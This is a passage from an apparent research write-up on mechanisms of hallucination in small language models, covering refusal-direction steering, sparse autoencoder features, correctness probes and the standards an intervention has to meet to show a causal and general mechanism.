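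Pushing the other way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct. The direction affects whether the model starts a refusal but has little effect on which questions it can answer correctly. Kazei also used a sparse autoencoder to search for separate features of refusals and wrong answers. One of its 32,768 features produced the refusal's opening word. The features most typical of wrong answers reflected topic and phrasing, and none seemed to mark made-up answers. The autoencoder captured only about half the variation in these hidden states, so it could have missed such a feature.

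If an invented answer is just what a model writes when it doesn't decline, there may be no internal state that marks it. A detector could find that the refusal signal is missing, but that signal is also missing when the model answers correctly.

Llama 3.2 3B is a possible exception. On two trivia datasets, even with refusals left out, predictions of whether an answer would be correct were 18 to 21 percentage points more accurate when made from the model's hidden states than from the question. When Kazei moved correctness probes between these datasets and the original questions, the probes kept 81% of their advantage over always predicting the more common label. But the transfer test counted refusals as incorrect, and Llama refused often, so part of what transferred may be a signal of refusal rather than correctness. The same kind of probe did not transfer in Qwen or Gemma.

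### What an intervention has to show

A signal counts as part of a mechanism for hallucination only if changing it changes how often the model makes unsupported claims. Many signals that detect hallucination well have not met this standard. For example, suppressing H-neurons did not reduce ordinary factual errors, and steering along a general truth direction shifted the model slightly towards wrong answers.

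Researchers also have to show that an arbitrary change of the same size has a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, a weak push along Kazei's refusal direction turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for random directions. With a push about three times as strong, the figures were 40% and up to 20%, respectively. Kazei judged complete replies, since judging only the opening words would have greatly exaggerated the effect in Qwen.

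When a model lacks a fact, an intervention can at best make it decline or hedge. An intervention that makes the model more cautious about everything will also do this, so researchers can check for selectivity by subtracting the increase in refusals on questions the model can answer from the increase on questions it can't. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, amplifying the abstention-promoting components increased refusals by 9.9 percentage points on questions the model couldn't answer and 9.5 on those it could, a difference of only 0.4. The combined direction that Galeone and colleagues tested gives a difference of at least 31 points, so it is far more selective, though they tested it on a small set of questions with mostly invented names.

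Adding a signal tests whether it is enough to cause a hallucination, and removing it tests whether hallucination depends on it. To show that a mechanism is general, researchers need to run both tests on material they did not use to find the signal. They could, for example, locate a signal with questions about unknown people and then remove it while the model summarises news articles. If the mechanism is general, the summaries should contain fewer unsupported details without becoming repetitive or losing facts that the articles support. The tests should also include errors that come from strong associations. If an intervention stopped a model from inventing Adam Kalai's birthday but not from saying that Obama was born in Chicago, the signal would be specific to missing knowledge rather than common to hallucination in general.
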